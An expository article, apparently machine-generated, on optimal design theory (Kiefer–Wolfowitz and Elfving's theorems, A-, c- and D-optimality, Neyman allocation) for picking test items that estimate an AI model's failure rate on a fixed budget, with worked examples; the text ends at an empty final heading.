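# Optimal design theory for choosing the test items that estimate an AI model's failure rate on a fixed budget

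## The problem of estimating a failure rate from a limited number of tests

Optimal design theory is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing observations to get the most precise estimate on a fixed budget. The Danish statistician Kirstine Smith published designs of this kind for polynomial curves in 1918, and statisticians have since used the theory in fields such as pharmacology. Testing an AI model poses the same problem. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model answers wrongly, breaks a rule or leaves a task unfinished may have thousands of possible tests and money for only a few hundred.

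A *test item*, or probe, is a prompt or task together with a rule for deciding whether the model's response is a failure. The *pool* is the finite set of items from which the evaluator may choose, such as a published benchmark. The *target distribution* gives each input x a weight w(x). The *failure rate* is the average probability of failure over that distribution, which is the sum of w(x)p(x) over all inputs, where p(x) is the probability that the model fails on input x. Each p(x) may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can fail a prompt on one run and pass it on another.

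### Three targets of estimation

Evaluators use the word "performance" for at least three quantities. One is the failure rate on the pool, with every item counting equally. Another is the failure rate in use, with items weighted to match the inputs people will send. A third is a latent ability score, a number that a statistical model assigns to the tested system to explain its pattern of passes and failures.

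The US standards agency NIST draws part of this distinction in its *New Report* of February 2026, which separates benchmark accuracy, measured on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy carry extra uncertainty about which questions ended up in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy equals accuracy in use only if the benchmark's questions resemble those users ask and appear in the same proportions. Researchers at Princeton University, responding to a separate NIST draft, pointed to a growing number of field reports of AI agents performing differently in deployment than on benchmarks.

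Latent ability comes from psychometrics, the statistics of human testing. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use an item response model in which the probability of a correct answer is logistic(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply success rises with ability. With a = 1, a system of ability 1 fails about 5% of items of difficulty −2 and about 73% of items of difficulty 2. Calculating a failure rate therefore requires the difficulties of the inputs as well as θ. Estimates of θ can be compared across easy and hard sets of items, while raw averages depend on the difficulty of the set. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) reports that ability estimates carried over to new questions much better than average scores did.

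### The baseline: a simple random sample

The simplest method is to draw n items at random, run the model once on each, and report the share of failures. Each result is scored 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. If the true failure rate is p, each score has mean p and variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that variance is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and its long-run average. If the true rate is 10%, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 items and 1.5 with 400, so halving it takes four times as many tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score and forming a 95% interval from 1.96 standard errors either way. For 400 items and an observed rate of 10%, that interval runs from 7.1% to 12.9%.

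The formula assumes that the items are drawn from an infinite pool. *Design-based, model-based, and model-assisted approach for sampling and inference* (Brus) explains that, for the rate on a finite pool of N items, sampling without replacement multiplies the variance by (1 − n/N). Testing 400 items out of 1,000 therefore reduces the standard error from 1.5 points to about 1.2. The full reduction applies only if the model would get the same result on an item every time, because variance from the model's randomness remains even after testing the whole pool once.

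Related items increase the uncertainty more. The reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, and Miller found that standard errors allowing for this were about three times those that treat the questions as independent. Rare failures are also a problem, because the usual confidence interval is very unreliable in small samples when the true proportion is near 0 or 1. *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm* uses this weakness as its first example against relying on large-sample formulas. If the tests produce no failures, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is absurd, so the evaluator needs a different kind of bound.

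A standard error measures only scatter. *Bias* is the difference between an estimator's long-run average and the true value, and *mean squared error* is the variance plus the bias squared. Suppose again that the true failure rate is 10%. A random sample of 100 items has no bias and a standard error of 3 points, so its mean squared error is 9. A cleverly chosen set of 100 items might give estimates that centre on 8% with a standard error of 1 point, for a lower mean squared error of 1 + 4 = 5. But its 95% intervals would contain the true rate slightly less than half the time, and the data may not reveal this. With 400 items, the random sample has the lower mean squared error. Its error falls to 2.25, while the clever set's falls only to 4.25 because its bias is still 2 points.

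### Why the choice of items matters

Items differ in how uncertain their outcomes are. Suppose half the items in a pool are routine and the model fails 1% of them, while the other half are hard and it fails 19%, so the overall failure rate is 10%. An evaluator who knew the two groups in advance could test 80 routine items and 320 hard ones, then average the two group rates with equal weight. The standard error would be 1.23 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a simple random sample of 400 items. A simple random sample would need about 595 items to reach 1.23. The improvement comes from running fewer tests on routine items, whose outcomes are nearly certain, and it depends on sorting the items correctly before seeing the results.

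Items also differ in how much they tell us about a model's ability. In the item response model, one answer adds a²p(1 − p) to the precision of the ability estimate, where p is the chance of success. This amount is largest at p = 0.5. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, notes that it falls to half its peak at success rates of about 15% and 85%, and proposes testing new agents only on tasks that 30–70% of earlier attempts solved. This preserved the ranking of agents better than their absolute scores. A task that a model always fails adds nothing to the precision of its ability estimate but counts fully towards its failure rate.

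Repeating items is a weaker use of the budget than adding new ones. Miller works through a case in which difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that differences between items contribute 1/12 to the variance and the randomness of answers contributes 1/6. Asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third but doubles the calls to the model. With 400 calls, the variance is 0.00063 for 400 items asked once and 0.00083 for 200 items asked twice. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a similar result for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. In one analysis, differences between items made up 71% of the variance and prompt wording about 6%, and the recommended plan was to use all the available items before adding alternative wordings.

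### What a test item costs

Testing an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools, costs far more than asking a model a short multiple-choice question. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), and doing each run eight times would cost roughly $320,000. In Ndzomga's figures from the same leaderboard, the median price of one task on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, is $3.26, with a range from $0.08 to $32. Four hundred such tasks would cost about $1,300 at the median price and $12,800 at the top price. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports a cost of more than $2,200 for a single pass of the most expensive of three models over a related benchmark with images.

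Marking a model's answers can cost more than running the model. In PaperBench, where agents try to replicate 20 research papers, Hugging Face puts an agent's run at $400 per paper and the marking at $66 with a small AI judge, or about $830 with a stronger one. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) considers a setting where only experts can judge the answers, so the evaluator has to limit how many are marked. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on cheaper evaluation, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state clearly which unit of cost a method saves, since a method that halves the human marking may not reduce the computing bill.

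Cutting each test short uses less of the budget but can bias the estimated failure rate. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that tasks which take people longer also take agents more tokens, the units of text that models read and write. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. An evaluator who counts those runs as failures will overstate how often the model would fail with a larger cap.

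### The linear model and the information matrix

To compare one set of items with another before running any of them, an evaluator needs a rule that turns a list of items into a predicted error. The standard starting point is the linear model

y = f(x)′θ + noise.

Here y is the mark on item x, f(x) is a vector of features known in advance (topic, length, an estimate of difficulty), and θ is a vector of unknown coefficients, one per feature. Item response models also use the letter θ, but for a single ability score. The product f(x)′θ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its coefficient. The noise has mean zero and variance σ²(x).

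Each chosen item x contributes the matrix f(x)f(x)′/σ²(x), which contains the pairwise products of the item's features divided by its noise variance, so noisier items contribute less. The average of these matrices over the n chosen items is the *information matrix* M. If the noise is independent across items and the evaluator fits θ by weighted least squares, the variance of the estimate is M⁻¹/n.

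For the two-group pool, let f(x) be (1, 0) for a routine item and (0, 1) for a hard one, so that θ holds the two failure rates. The noise variances are 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 and 0.19 × 0.81 = 0.1539. With 80 routine and 320 hard items, M has 0.2/0.0099 = 20.2 and 0.8/0.1539 = 5.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Inverting M and dividing by 400 gives variances of 0.000124 and 0.000481 for the two estimated rates. The overall rate is the average of the two, so the variance of its estimate is a quarter of the sum of their variances, or 0.000151, whose square root is the 1.23 points found above. This calculation uses the failure rates that the test is meant to estimate.

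The contributions add up, but the variance depends on the inverse of their sum, so an item's value depends on which other items are chosen. A tenth near-copy of an item is worth less than the first. The evaluator therefore cannot in general score items one at a time and take the top n, but has to compare whole sets. There are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 items from 1,000. *Near-Optimal Discrete Optimization for Experimental Design* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2017) lists six common criteria for the best set, each of which reduces M to one number in a different way, and states that exact optimisation is NP-hard for five of them. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. *A First-Order Algorithm for the A-Optimal Experimental Design Problem* (2013) describes the classical way to avoid this difficulty, which is to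 let the number of tests grow without limit, so that a probability distribution over items replaces the whole-number counts.

### Model-based and design-based estimates

An evaluator can use the features of items to estimate failure rates for items that haven't been tested. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard items, with difficulty scores of 0, ½ and 1, and the evaluator assumes that the failure rate rises in a straight line with the score. Testing only the easy and hard items is then enough to fit the line and estimate the rate for the medium items. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. But if the true rates are 2%, 4% and 30%, the line gives 16% for both the medium items and the whole pool, when the true rates are 4% and 12%. More tests of easy and hard items will not remove this error. The failure rate in a simple random sample from the same pool averages 12%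 over repeated draws, however failure depends on difficulty.

The straight-line figure is a *model-based* estimate, which is right only if the assumed model is right. The random sample gives a *design-based* estimate, which is justified because the evaluator drew the items with known probabilities. Brus explains that the two approaches differ in what they treat as random. A design-based estimate is unbiased if its errors average to zero over all the samples that could have been drawn from the fixed population, whereas a model-based estimate is unbiased if its errors average to zero over all the populations the model could have generated, with the sample held fixed. In one of Brus's simulations, of a field simulated with a mean of 10, a standard model-based predictor was unbiased in the model-based sense but overestimated by 0.48 on average when the sample favoured high values.

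A design-based estimate requires every item in the population to have a positive chance of selection, and the evaluator must know that chance for the items drawn. The marks must be correct and complete. If an agent run crashes or the judge is unreliable, the estimate again depends on assumptions. The usual confidence intervals also require a sample large enough for the normal approximation. The conclusion applies only to the population sampled, so a random sample from a benchmark supports a claim about that benchmark. Extending the claim to the failure rate in use takes a further assumption, because nobody can sample at random from future inputs.

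A model-based estimate does not require a random draw, but it does require the right features, the right form of the relationship, and a tested system that follows the same pattern as the systems on which the evaluator fitted any item difficulties. With data from 22 language models on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, NIST obtained narrower intervals from a statistical model than from simple averages, with similar central estimates. Brus recommends the design-based approach where valid error statements matter more than efficiency, and generally where the aim is to estimate a population mean, and recommends models for mapping how a quantity varies from place to place. An overall failure rate is a population mean, so there is a strong case for random selection here. A model can still guide the draw. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* uses a surrogate,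 another model whose uncertainty stands in for the tested model's, to decide how many items to mark in each group, and selects the items within each group at random. A poor surrogate then reduces precision without introducing bias.

### Kinds of evidence

Theorems establish which design is best if the assumptions hold, and robustness results bound the loss when an assumption fails in a specified way. Replay studies hide most of a completed results table and check how well a chosen subset recovers the full table. They therefore measure a design's accuracy only for past models on the pool's own items. Trials of randomised selection can check whether estimates centre on the pool's failure rate and whether intervals contain that rate as often as they should. Observing benchmarks in use can reveal leaked items and developers who tune their models to the test, though it rarely identifies a single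 cause.

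## The classical theorems on designs as probability weights

Smith (1918), in *On the Standard Deviations of Adjusted and Interpolated Values*, asked where an experimenter should place n observations along a range to fit a polynomial curve. A polynomial of degree m has m + 1 coefficients. Smith proved that if every observation has noise variance σ², the largest variance of the fitted curve over the range is at least (m + 1)σ²/n. Up to degree six, m + 1 equal groups of observations at particular points reach this minimum. For a straight line the groups go at the two ends of the range, and for a quadratic at the ends and the middle. Smith warned that the experimenter must know the degree beforehand, because so few groups leave no way to check the shape of the curve.

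Elfving (1952), in *Optimum Allocation in Linear Regression Theory*, generalized the problem from polynomials to any collection of sources of observations, each of which the experimenter can use as often as desired. With two unknown coefficients, the best allocation for estimating one weighted sum of them needs only two sources, and the best allocation for estimating both needs two or three. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, extended their 1959 results and proved the theorem from which most later work starts. Using this theorem, one can determine whether a design is optimal by checking one inequality for each candidate item.

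### Replacing counts with weights

An exact design is a list of whole tests, in which item x₁ appears n₁ times, item x₂ appears n₂ times, and so on up to the budget n. Finding the best list means choosing the items and their whole-number counts together. An approximate design drops the whole numbers. It is a probability measure ξ on the pool, which gives each item x a share ξ(x) of the budget. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. The information matrix becomes a weighted sum:

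M(ξ) = Σ ξ(x) f(x)f(x)′.

Here f(x) is the item's feature vector divided by the standard deviation of its noise, so every item has noise variance 1. Gössler, Hofer and Goessler (2026), in *Deriving the Variance-Minimizing Design for Standard Addition via c-Optimality*, use the same rescaling for chemical measurements whose noise grows with concentration. They point out that the experimenter needs to know the noise variances only up to a common factor. As before, the estimated coefficients have variance matrix M(ξ)⁻¹/n.

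Describing designs by shares instead of run counts makes it possible to average them. Any weighted average of two sets of shares is another set of shares, whereas averaging three runs of an item with four gives three and a half runs, which no evaluator can carry out. The information matrix of the averaged design is the same weighted average of the two original information matrices. The attainable matrices therefore form a convex set, meaning that the line segment between any two of them lies within the set.

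The quantity to minimise is convex too. A-optimality minimises the trace of M⁻¹, the sum of its diagonal entries, which is n times the sum of the coefficients' variances. For any two invertible information matrices M and R, some invertible matrix A turns M into the identity matrix (AMA′ = I) and R into a diagonal matrix with positive entries b₁, …, b_k. The trace of the inverse of (1 − α)M + αR is then a sum of terms cᵢ/(1 − α + αbᵢ), where each cᵢ is positive and does not depend on α. Each term is a convex function of α, so the sum is as well. A local minimum of a convex function is also a global one, so an algorithm that can find no small improvement has found the best design.

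Every exact design has an approximate counterpart with shares nᵢ/n, so the best approximate design sets a lower bound that no exact design can beat. Kiefer and Wolfowitz note that some exact design comes within a factor of 1 + O(1/n) of this bound. Shares such as 0.586 must still be converted to whole numbers of tests, and *Efficient rounding of approximate designs* (Pukelsheim and Rieder, 1992) gives a general method for doing so.

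### Why few items carry weight

Optimal designs usually give most of the pool no weight. With k features, the information matrix M(ξ) is symmetric and has D = k(k + 1)/2 distinct entries, so it can be treated as a point in D-dimensional space. It is a weighted average of the points f(x)f(x)′. By Carathéodory's theorem, any average of points in D dimensions is also an average of at most D + 1 of them. An optimal design needs at most D, because its matrix lies on the boundary of the attainable set. If the matrix lay inside, the evaluator could multiply it by some factor greater than 1 and get another attainable matrix with smaller variances.

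Some optimal design therefore uses at most k(k + 1)/2 items, however large the pool is. The limit is three for two features, in line with Elfving's "two or three", and 55 for ten features. Pukelsheim's *On Linear Regression Designs Which Maximize Information* gives a smaller limit when the experimenter wants to estimate only some combinations of the coefficients. For a single weighted sum, the limit is k. A design that estimates all k coefficients needs at least k items, because M has no inverse with fewer.

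The general limit can be far higher than the number of points needed. De la Garza (1954), in *Spacing of Information in Polynomial Regression*, showed that for a polynomial of degree m, observations at m + 1 points can always match the variances from observations at more points. A polynomial of degree six therefore needs only seven points, while the general limit is 28. Gössler and colleagues found a similar result for standard addition, in which a chemist adds known amounts of a substance to a sample and extrapolates back to the original concentration. As long as the noise does not fall as concentration rises, the best design uses two levels, no addition and one added amount, whereas laboratories commonly use three to five.

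Many items in a test pool may share the same feature vector. The theory treats them as interchangeable, so the limit applies to distinct feature vectors. If an optimal design gives 40% of the budget to hard items and all hard items have the same features, the evaluator can spread that 40% over hundreds of hard items without changing M.

### The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem

The 1960 theorem concerns two ways of measuring how good a design is. One is the determinant of M⁻¹, which is smallest when the joint confidence region for the coefficients has the smallest volume. A design that minimises it is D-optimal. The other is the largest variance among the model's predictions for the candidate items. With n tests, the prediction f(x)′θ has variance d(x; ξ)/n, where

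d(x; ξ) = f(x)′M(ξ)⁻¹f(x).

Kiefer and Wolfowitz assume k linearly independent features whose values form a compact set, which is automatic for a finite pool. They prove that the following statements about ξ are equivalent:

- ξ maximises det M(ξ), and so minimises the determinant of the inverse;
- ξ minimises the largest value of d(x; ξ) over all x;
- the largest value of d(x; ξ) over all x is exactly k, the number of parameters.

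They also prove that all such designs have the same information matrix and that any mixture of them is again optimal.

The proof begins with the average of d(x; ξ), weighting each item by its share of the budget. This average is the trace of M⁻¹M, which is k, so the largest value of d(x; ξ) is at least k for every design. Smith's minimum of (m + 1)σ²/n came from the same kind of average. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) shows in a short modern proof that if the evaluator moves a small share of the budget to item x, log det M changes at the rate d(x; ξ) − k. At a maximum of log det M, no such move can increase it, so d(x; ξ) ≤ k for every item. Because log det M is concave, any design that meets this condition also maximizes log det M.

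The earlier pool has easy, medium and hard items with difficulty scores of 0, ½ and 1. With a straight-line model and the same noise variance for every item, taken as the unit, the feature vectors are (1, 0), (1, ½) and (1, 1). The coefficients are the failure rate of easy items and the rise from easy to hard. A design of half easy and half hard items gives d = 2 for easy, 1 for medium and 2 for hard. The largest value equals the number of parameters, so this design is D-optimal. Equal thirds give 2.5, 1 and 2.5, and fail the test because the largest value exceeds 2.

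### The version for A-optimality

The determinant was the easiest criterion to treat, and theorems for other criteria came later. Kiefer (1974), in *General Equivalence Theory for Optimum Designs (Approximate Theory)*, gave a general form and credited Karlin, Studden and Fedorov with the version for linear criteria, which include A-optimality. *Approximation of a Maximum-Submodular-Coverage problem involving spectral functions* (2010) identifies these theorems as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test in optimisation for a minimum under constraints.

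The A-optimality version comes from the same kind of derivative. Let M be invertible, and move a small share α of the budget from the current design to item x, taking it from all the other items in proportion. The information matrix becomes

M_α = (1 − α)M + αf(x)f(x)′.

Its rate of change at α = 0 is f(x)f(x)′ − M. When a matrix changes at rate H, its inverse changes at rate −M⁻¹HM⁻¹. Substituting and taking the trace gives the rate of change of tr M⁻¹:

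tr M⁻¹ − f(x)′M⁻²f(x).

The *gain* of item x is g(x) = f(x)′M⁻²f(x), the squared length of the vector M⁻¹f(x). One extra test of x lowers the sum of the variances by about g(x)/n². If an item's gain exceeds tr M⁻¹, the derivative is negative, and shifting a little of the budget to that item improves the design.

Suppose instead that no item's gain exceeds tr M⁻¹. The derivative towards any rival design is a weighted average of the derivatives towards single items, so it cannot be negative. A convex function that does not fall at the start of a line does not fall anywhere along it, so no rival has a smaller trace. This proves the theorem in both directions: a design ξ with M invertible is A-optimal if and only if

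f(x)′M⁻²f(x) ≤ tr M⁻¹ for every x in the pool.

Equality holds at every item with positive weight. The average gain under the design's own weights is tr(M⁻²M) = tr M⁻¹, which is the upper limit, and an average can equal its upper limit only if every value with positive weight equals that limit. At the optimum, one more test gives the same gain on every item in use, and no unused item would give a larger gain. For a pool of 1,000 items, we can therefore check a design with 1,000 inequalities, without comparing whole sets of items.

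### A guarantee for designs that are not quite optimal

The gains also show how far a design can be from the best. The *efficiency* of a design is the smallest possible value of tr M⁻¹ divided by the design's own value. A design with efficiency 0.95 needs 400 tests to match the best design with 380.

Let g_max be the largest gain in the pool, and let R be the information matrix of any rival design with an inverse. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for matrices gives

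(tr M⁻¹)² ≤ tr(M⁻¹RM⁻¹) × tr R⁻¹.

The factor tr(M⁻¹RM⁻¹) is the average of the gains weighted by the rival's shares, so it is at most g_max. Rearranging gives

tr R⁻¹ / tr M⁻¹ ≥ tr M⁻¹ / g_max.

This holds for every competing design, including the best one, so the efficiency of the current design is at least tr M⁻¹/g_max. The same bound follows from Pukelsheim's duality theorem, which pairs the search for the best design with a second optimisation problem whose solutions limit how good any design can be.

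The evaluator can calculate this ratio without knowing the optimal design, so it works as a certificate. Anyone with the feature vectors, the noise variances and the proposed shares can recompute it, whatever method produced the shares. The ratio can also serve as a stopping rule. A typical algorithm starts with equal shares, calculates M and all the gains, moves weight towards the items with the largest gains, and repeats these steps until the ratio passes a chosen level.

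Tong (2022), in *Differential evolution variants for Searching D- and A-optimal designs*, accepts any design with an efficiency of at least 95%. The paper gives the lower bound on efficiency as 2 − g_max/tr M⁻¹, where g_max is the largest gain. This bound is weaker than the ratio tr M⁻¹/g_max except at the optimum, where both equal 1. For example, if g_max is twice the trace, the ratio guarantees an efficiency of 50%, but Tong's bound is 0.

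### A two-feature example

In the pool of easy, medium and hard items, a design that puts half its weight on easy items and half on hard items has an information matrix with rows (1, ½) and (½, ½) and determinant ¼. The inverse matrix has rows (2, −2) and (−2, 4) and trace 6.

Multiplying the inverse by the easy items' vector (1, 0) gives (2, −2), whose squared length is 8. The hard items' vector (1, 1) gives (0, 2), with squared length 4, and the medium items' vector (1, ½) gives (1, 0), with squared length 1. The easy items' gain of 8 exceeds the trace of 6, so the D-optimal design is not A-optimal and needs more easy items. Its efficiency is guaranteed to be at least 6/8, or 75%.

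If hard items have a share w and easy items 1 − w, the estimated rate for easy items has variance 1/(1 − w), and the estimated rise from easy to hard has variance 1/(1 − w) + 1/w. The trace is the sum of these variances, 2/(1 − w) + 1/w, which is smallest when the shares of easy and hard items are in the ratio √2 to 1. The exact optimum is therefore 58.6% easy items and 41.4% hard items, to one decimal place, with a trace of 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83. Easy items get the larger share because both estimates use their results.

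| Shares (easy, medium, hard) | tr M⁻¹ | Gains (easy, medium, hard) | Guaranteed efficiency | True efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 8.50 | 15.25, 1.00, 9.25 | 56% | 69% |
| ½, 0, ½ | 6.00 | 8.00, 1.00, 4.00 | 75% | 97% |
| 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 5.83 | 5.56, 0.87, 6.25 | 93% | 99.9% |
| 0.586, 0, 0.414 | 5.83 | 5.83, 0.85, 5.83 | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the easy and hard items both have gains equal to the trace, and the medium items fall far below it. The inequality therefore confirms that the calculation of w was right to leave medium items out. The guarantee is conservative away from the optimum. An algorithm that stops only when the guaranteed efficiency reaches 95% would reject the half-and-half design, even though that design's true efficiency is 97%.

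### Elfving's construction for a single weighted sum

The evaluator often wants one number, such as an average failure rate, that is a weighted sum c′θ of the coefficients. A design is c-optimal if it minimises the variance of the estimate of c′θ. To find these designs, Elfving plotted every feature vector f(x) together with its negative −f(x) and took the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all these points. A line from the origin in the direction of c leaves this shape at a point tc. This point is a weighted average of some of the plotted vectors, and the weights are the optimal shares of the budget. With n tests, the smallest possible variance is 1/(t²n).

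An unbiased linear estimate of c′θ multiplies the average result on each item xᵢ by some number uᵢ, and these multipliers must satisfy Σuᵢf(xᵢ) = c. If item xᵢ has share wᵢ, the variance is Σuᵢ²/(nwᵢ). For given multipliers, the best shares are proportional to |uᵢ|, which brings the variance to (Σ|uᵢ|)²/n. The best multipliers are therefore those that minimize Σ|uᵢ|. Dividing Σuᵢf(xᵢ) = c by Σ|uᵢ| expresses c/Σ|uᵢ| as a weighted average of the vectors f(xᵢ) and their negatives. This point lies in the hull, so the smallest sum corresponds to the farthest point that the line reaches inside the hull.

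In an exercise from *c-optimality, Elfving's theorem* (Sagnol, 2014), the best design counterintuitively leaves out the item that measures the target directly. The items have feature vectors (1, 0), (4, 1) and (4, 2), and the target is the first coefficient, so c = (1, 0). The line along c leaves the hull at (4/3, 0), which is two thirds of (4, 1) plus one third of −(4, 2). The best design therefore puts two thirds of the budget on (4, 1), one third on (4, 2) and nothing on (1, 0). Its variance is 9/16 of what the same number of direct measurements would give, because the two items it uses respond four times as strongly to the first coefficient and the second coefficient's contribution cancels.

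The point (1, 0) lies strictly inside the hull. *Computing Optimal Designs of multiresponse Experiments reduces to Second-Order Cone Programming* (2009) notes that no c-optimal design uses an item whose point lies there, whatever the vector c. For a finite pool the hull has flat sides, and finding the exit point is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly even with many items. For the earlier pool of routine and hard items, with failure rates of 1% and 19%, the construction gives shares of about 20% and 80%, a split known as Neyman allocation.

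A c-optimal design may have a singular information matrix, one with no inverse. An example is a design for estimating the average failure rate in the pool of easy, medium and hard items, again with a straight line and equal noise. If the three kinds are equally common, the average is the rate at difficulty ½, so c = (1, ½). The line along c leaves the hull at (1, ½), which is the medium items' vector, so testing only medium items is optimal. M is singular because the two coefficients cannot be estimated separately from those results, but the weighted sum that gives the average can be. Half easy and half hard items are also optimal, and so are equal thirds, because the vectors in each design average to (1, ½). The equal-thirds design is therefore fully efficient for the average, although its efficiency for the two separate coefficients is 69%.

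Elfving's theorem also covers singular designs, with M⁻¹ replaced by a generalised inverse, a matrix G for which MGM = M. The design must still be able to estimate c′θ, which requires c to be a linear combination of the feature vectors the design uses. For the inequality test, Pukelsheim proves that a design is c-optimal if and only if some generalised inverse G satisfies (f(x)′Gc)² ≤ c′Gc for every x, and reports that there are counterexamples to earlier claims that any generalised inverse works.

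For the medium-only design, the test appears to fail with the Moore–Penrose inverse, the usual default in software, because the left side is 1.44 for hard items and the right side is 1. With the generalised inverse whose rows are (1, 0) and (0, 0), both sides equal 1 for all three kinds of item, which proves that the design is optimal.

### What the theorems assume

The theory requires a correct model, meaning that the expected mark on every item equals the features times the coefficients, even on items the design never uses. In the earlier example with true rates of 2%, 4% and 30%, testing half easy and half hard items gave 16% for the pool instead of 12%. Testing only medium items would give 4% in the long run, and testing equal thirds would give the correct 12%. Under the theory, these three designs are equally good, because it compares their variances assuming a straight line that the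 true rates do not follow.

The evaluator must know the noise variances up to a common factor. For pass/fail marks, those variances depend on the failure rates being estimated. If the model fails 2% of easy items and 30% of hard ones, the A-optimal shares for the two coefficients change from 59% easy and 41% hard, which assume equal variances, to about 30% and 70%.

The observations must be independent, or at least uncorrelated, and the evaluator must be able to repeat them. Elfving's sources can be observed any number of times. Rerunning a prompt, however, gives no new information if the model always answers it the same way, and gives information only about that prompt if the model answers partly at random. An evaluator who wants to give 40% of the budget to one feature vector therefore needs enough different items with that vector.

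If no item may appear twice, each item's share has a ceiling of 1/n. *Nearly Optimal Subdata Selection* (2026) gives an equivalence theorem for designs with these ceilings. The single limit on gains becomes a threshold. In an optimal design, items at the ceiling have gains at or above the threshold, and unused items have gains at or below it.

The target average must stay fixed, because a design chosen for one average can be inefficient for another. The 80 routine and 320 hard items in the earlier example suit an average that weights both groups equally. If routine inputs turn out to make up 90% of use and the average is reweighted to match, the same results estimate it with a standard error of 1.02 percentage points. A simple random sample of 400 inputs from that use would have given a standard error of 0.82 points.

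Finally, the design must not affect the responses, because the theorems treat θ as the same whichever items carry weight. A developer who learns that a few items carry most of the weight can train the model on them, which lowers the failure rate on those items but not elsewhere. The inequality would still hold at every item, since it involves only the features, the noise variances and the shares.

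## Which optimality criterion matches an overall failure rate

An evaluator can use the equivalence theorem to confirm that a design is the best one under a given criterion, but still has to choose the criterion. The choice matters whenever there is more than one unknown coefficient, because budget spent on estimating one often does little to help estimate another. An evaluator who will publish a single failure rate needs a different design from one who will publish a separate rate for each type of prompt.

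### What each criterion minimises

Let φ(x) be an item's feature vector before division by the noise standard deviation, so f(x) = φ(x)/σ(x). The model predicts a failure rate of φ(x)′θ on item x, and with n tests the variance of this prediction is φ(x)′M⁻¹φ(x)/n. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review, defines the common criteria by the function of M⁻¹ that each minimises.

| Criterion | Quantity minimised | What the evaluator wants to know |
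|---|---|---|
| A | tr M⁻¹ | Every coefficient, with equal importance |
| c | c′M⁻¹c | One weighted sum of the coefficients |
| D | det M⁻¹ | All the coefficients jointly |
| G | Largest φ(x)′M⁻¹φ(x) | The failure rate on every item, including the one with the least certain prediction |
| I or V | Average φ(x)′M⁻¹φ(x) | The failure rates on individual items, on average |

Changing the units of the coefficients doesn't change a D-optimal design, but it can change the optimal design under the other criteria. If an evaluator records prompt length in thousands of words instead of words, the length coefficient becomes 1,000 times as large and its variance a million times as large. The A-optimal design then shifts towards estimating that coefficient. In *A-optimal Designs under Generalized Linear Models*, Yang, Chen and Yang (2026) therefore advise putting the factors on comparable scales before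 using A-optimality.

By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, D- and G-optimality are equivalent when every item has the same noise variance. When noise variances differ, the D-optimal design minimises the largest ratio of an item's prediction variance to its noise variance. A design that minimises the largest prediction variance itself, as in the table, can be very different from the D-optimal one.

A design that is optimal under one criterion can be far from optimal under another, despite the common rule of thumb that it will be nearly optimal under all of them. In a packaged-potato experiment with seven coefficients that Yang and colleagues reanalysed, the I-optimal design had an A-efficiency of 81% and the D-optimal design only 57%.

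### The failure rate as a weighted sum

With target weights w(x) and failure probabilities p(x) = φ(x)′θ, the overall failure rate is

Σ w(x)p(x) = Σ w(x)φ(x)′θ = c′θ, with c = Σ w(x)φ(x).

The vector c is the mean feature vector of the target distribution. If the features are a constant 1 and a difficulty score, c is 1 followed by the average difficulty over that distribution. The overall failure rate is thus a weighted sum of the coefficients, with weights given by c, and c-optimality minimises the variance of its estimate.

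I-optimality looks similar, but it minimises the average of the variances, while c-optimality minimises the variance of the average. Errors on different items can cancel in an average. If V is the covariance matrix of the features in the target distribution, the two quantities are related by

average of φ(x)′M⁻¹φ(x) = c′M⁻¹c + tr(M⁻¹V).

The last term measures how well the design distinguishes between inputs, which estimating an overall rate does not require. The medium-only design from the earlier straight-line example is c-optimal for the average, but its average prediction variance is infinite because it cannot predict the rate for easy or hard items.

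A-optimality can also serve if the evaluator weights it correctly. The weighted version, known as L-optimality, minimises tr(M⁻¹L) for a chosen matrix L. Setting L to the identity matrix gives ordinary A-optimality, and setting L = cc′ gives c-optimality. The Bayesian criteria, which replace M⁻¹ with the covariance matrix of the coefficients after combining the data with prior beliefs, follow the same pattern in *Optimality Criteria for Probabilistic Numerical Methods* (2019). Yeh and Zhou (2024), in *CVXSADes*, give a single optimality check for this whole family. If L = CC′, a design with an invertible M is optimal when

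f(x)′M⁻¹CC′M⁻¹f(x) ≤ tr(C′M⁻¹C) for every x in the pool.

These formulas require the overall failure rate to be linear in the coefficients. In a logistic model it is not, so the gradient replaces c. The gradient is the vector of rates at which the overall failure rate changes with each coefficient, and it depends on the unknown coefficients.

### Deriving Neyman allocation

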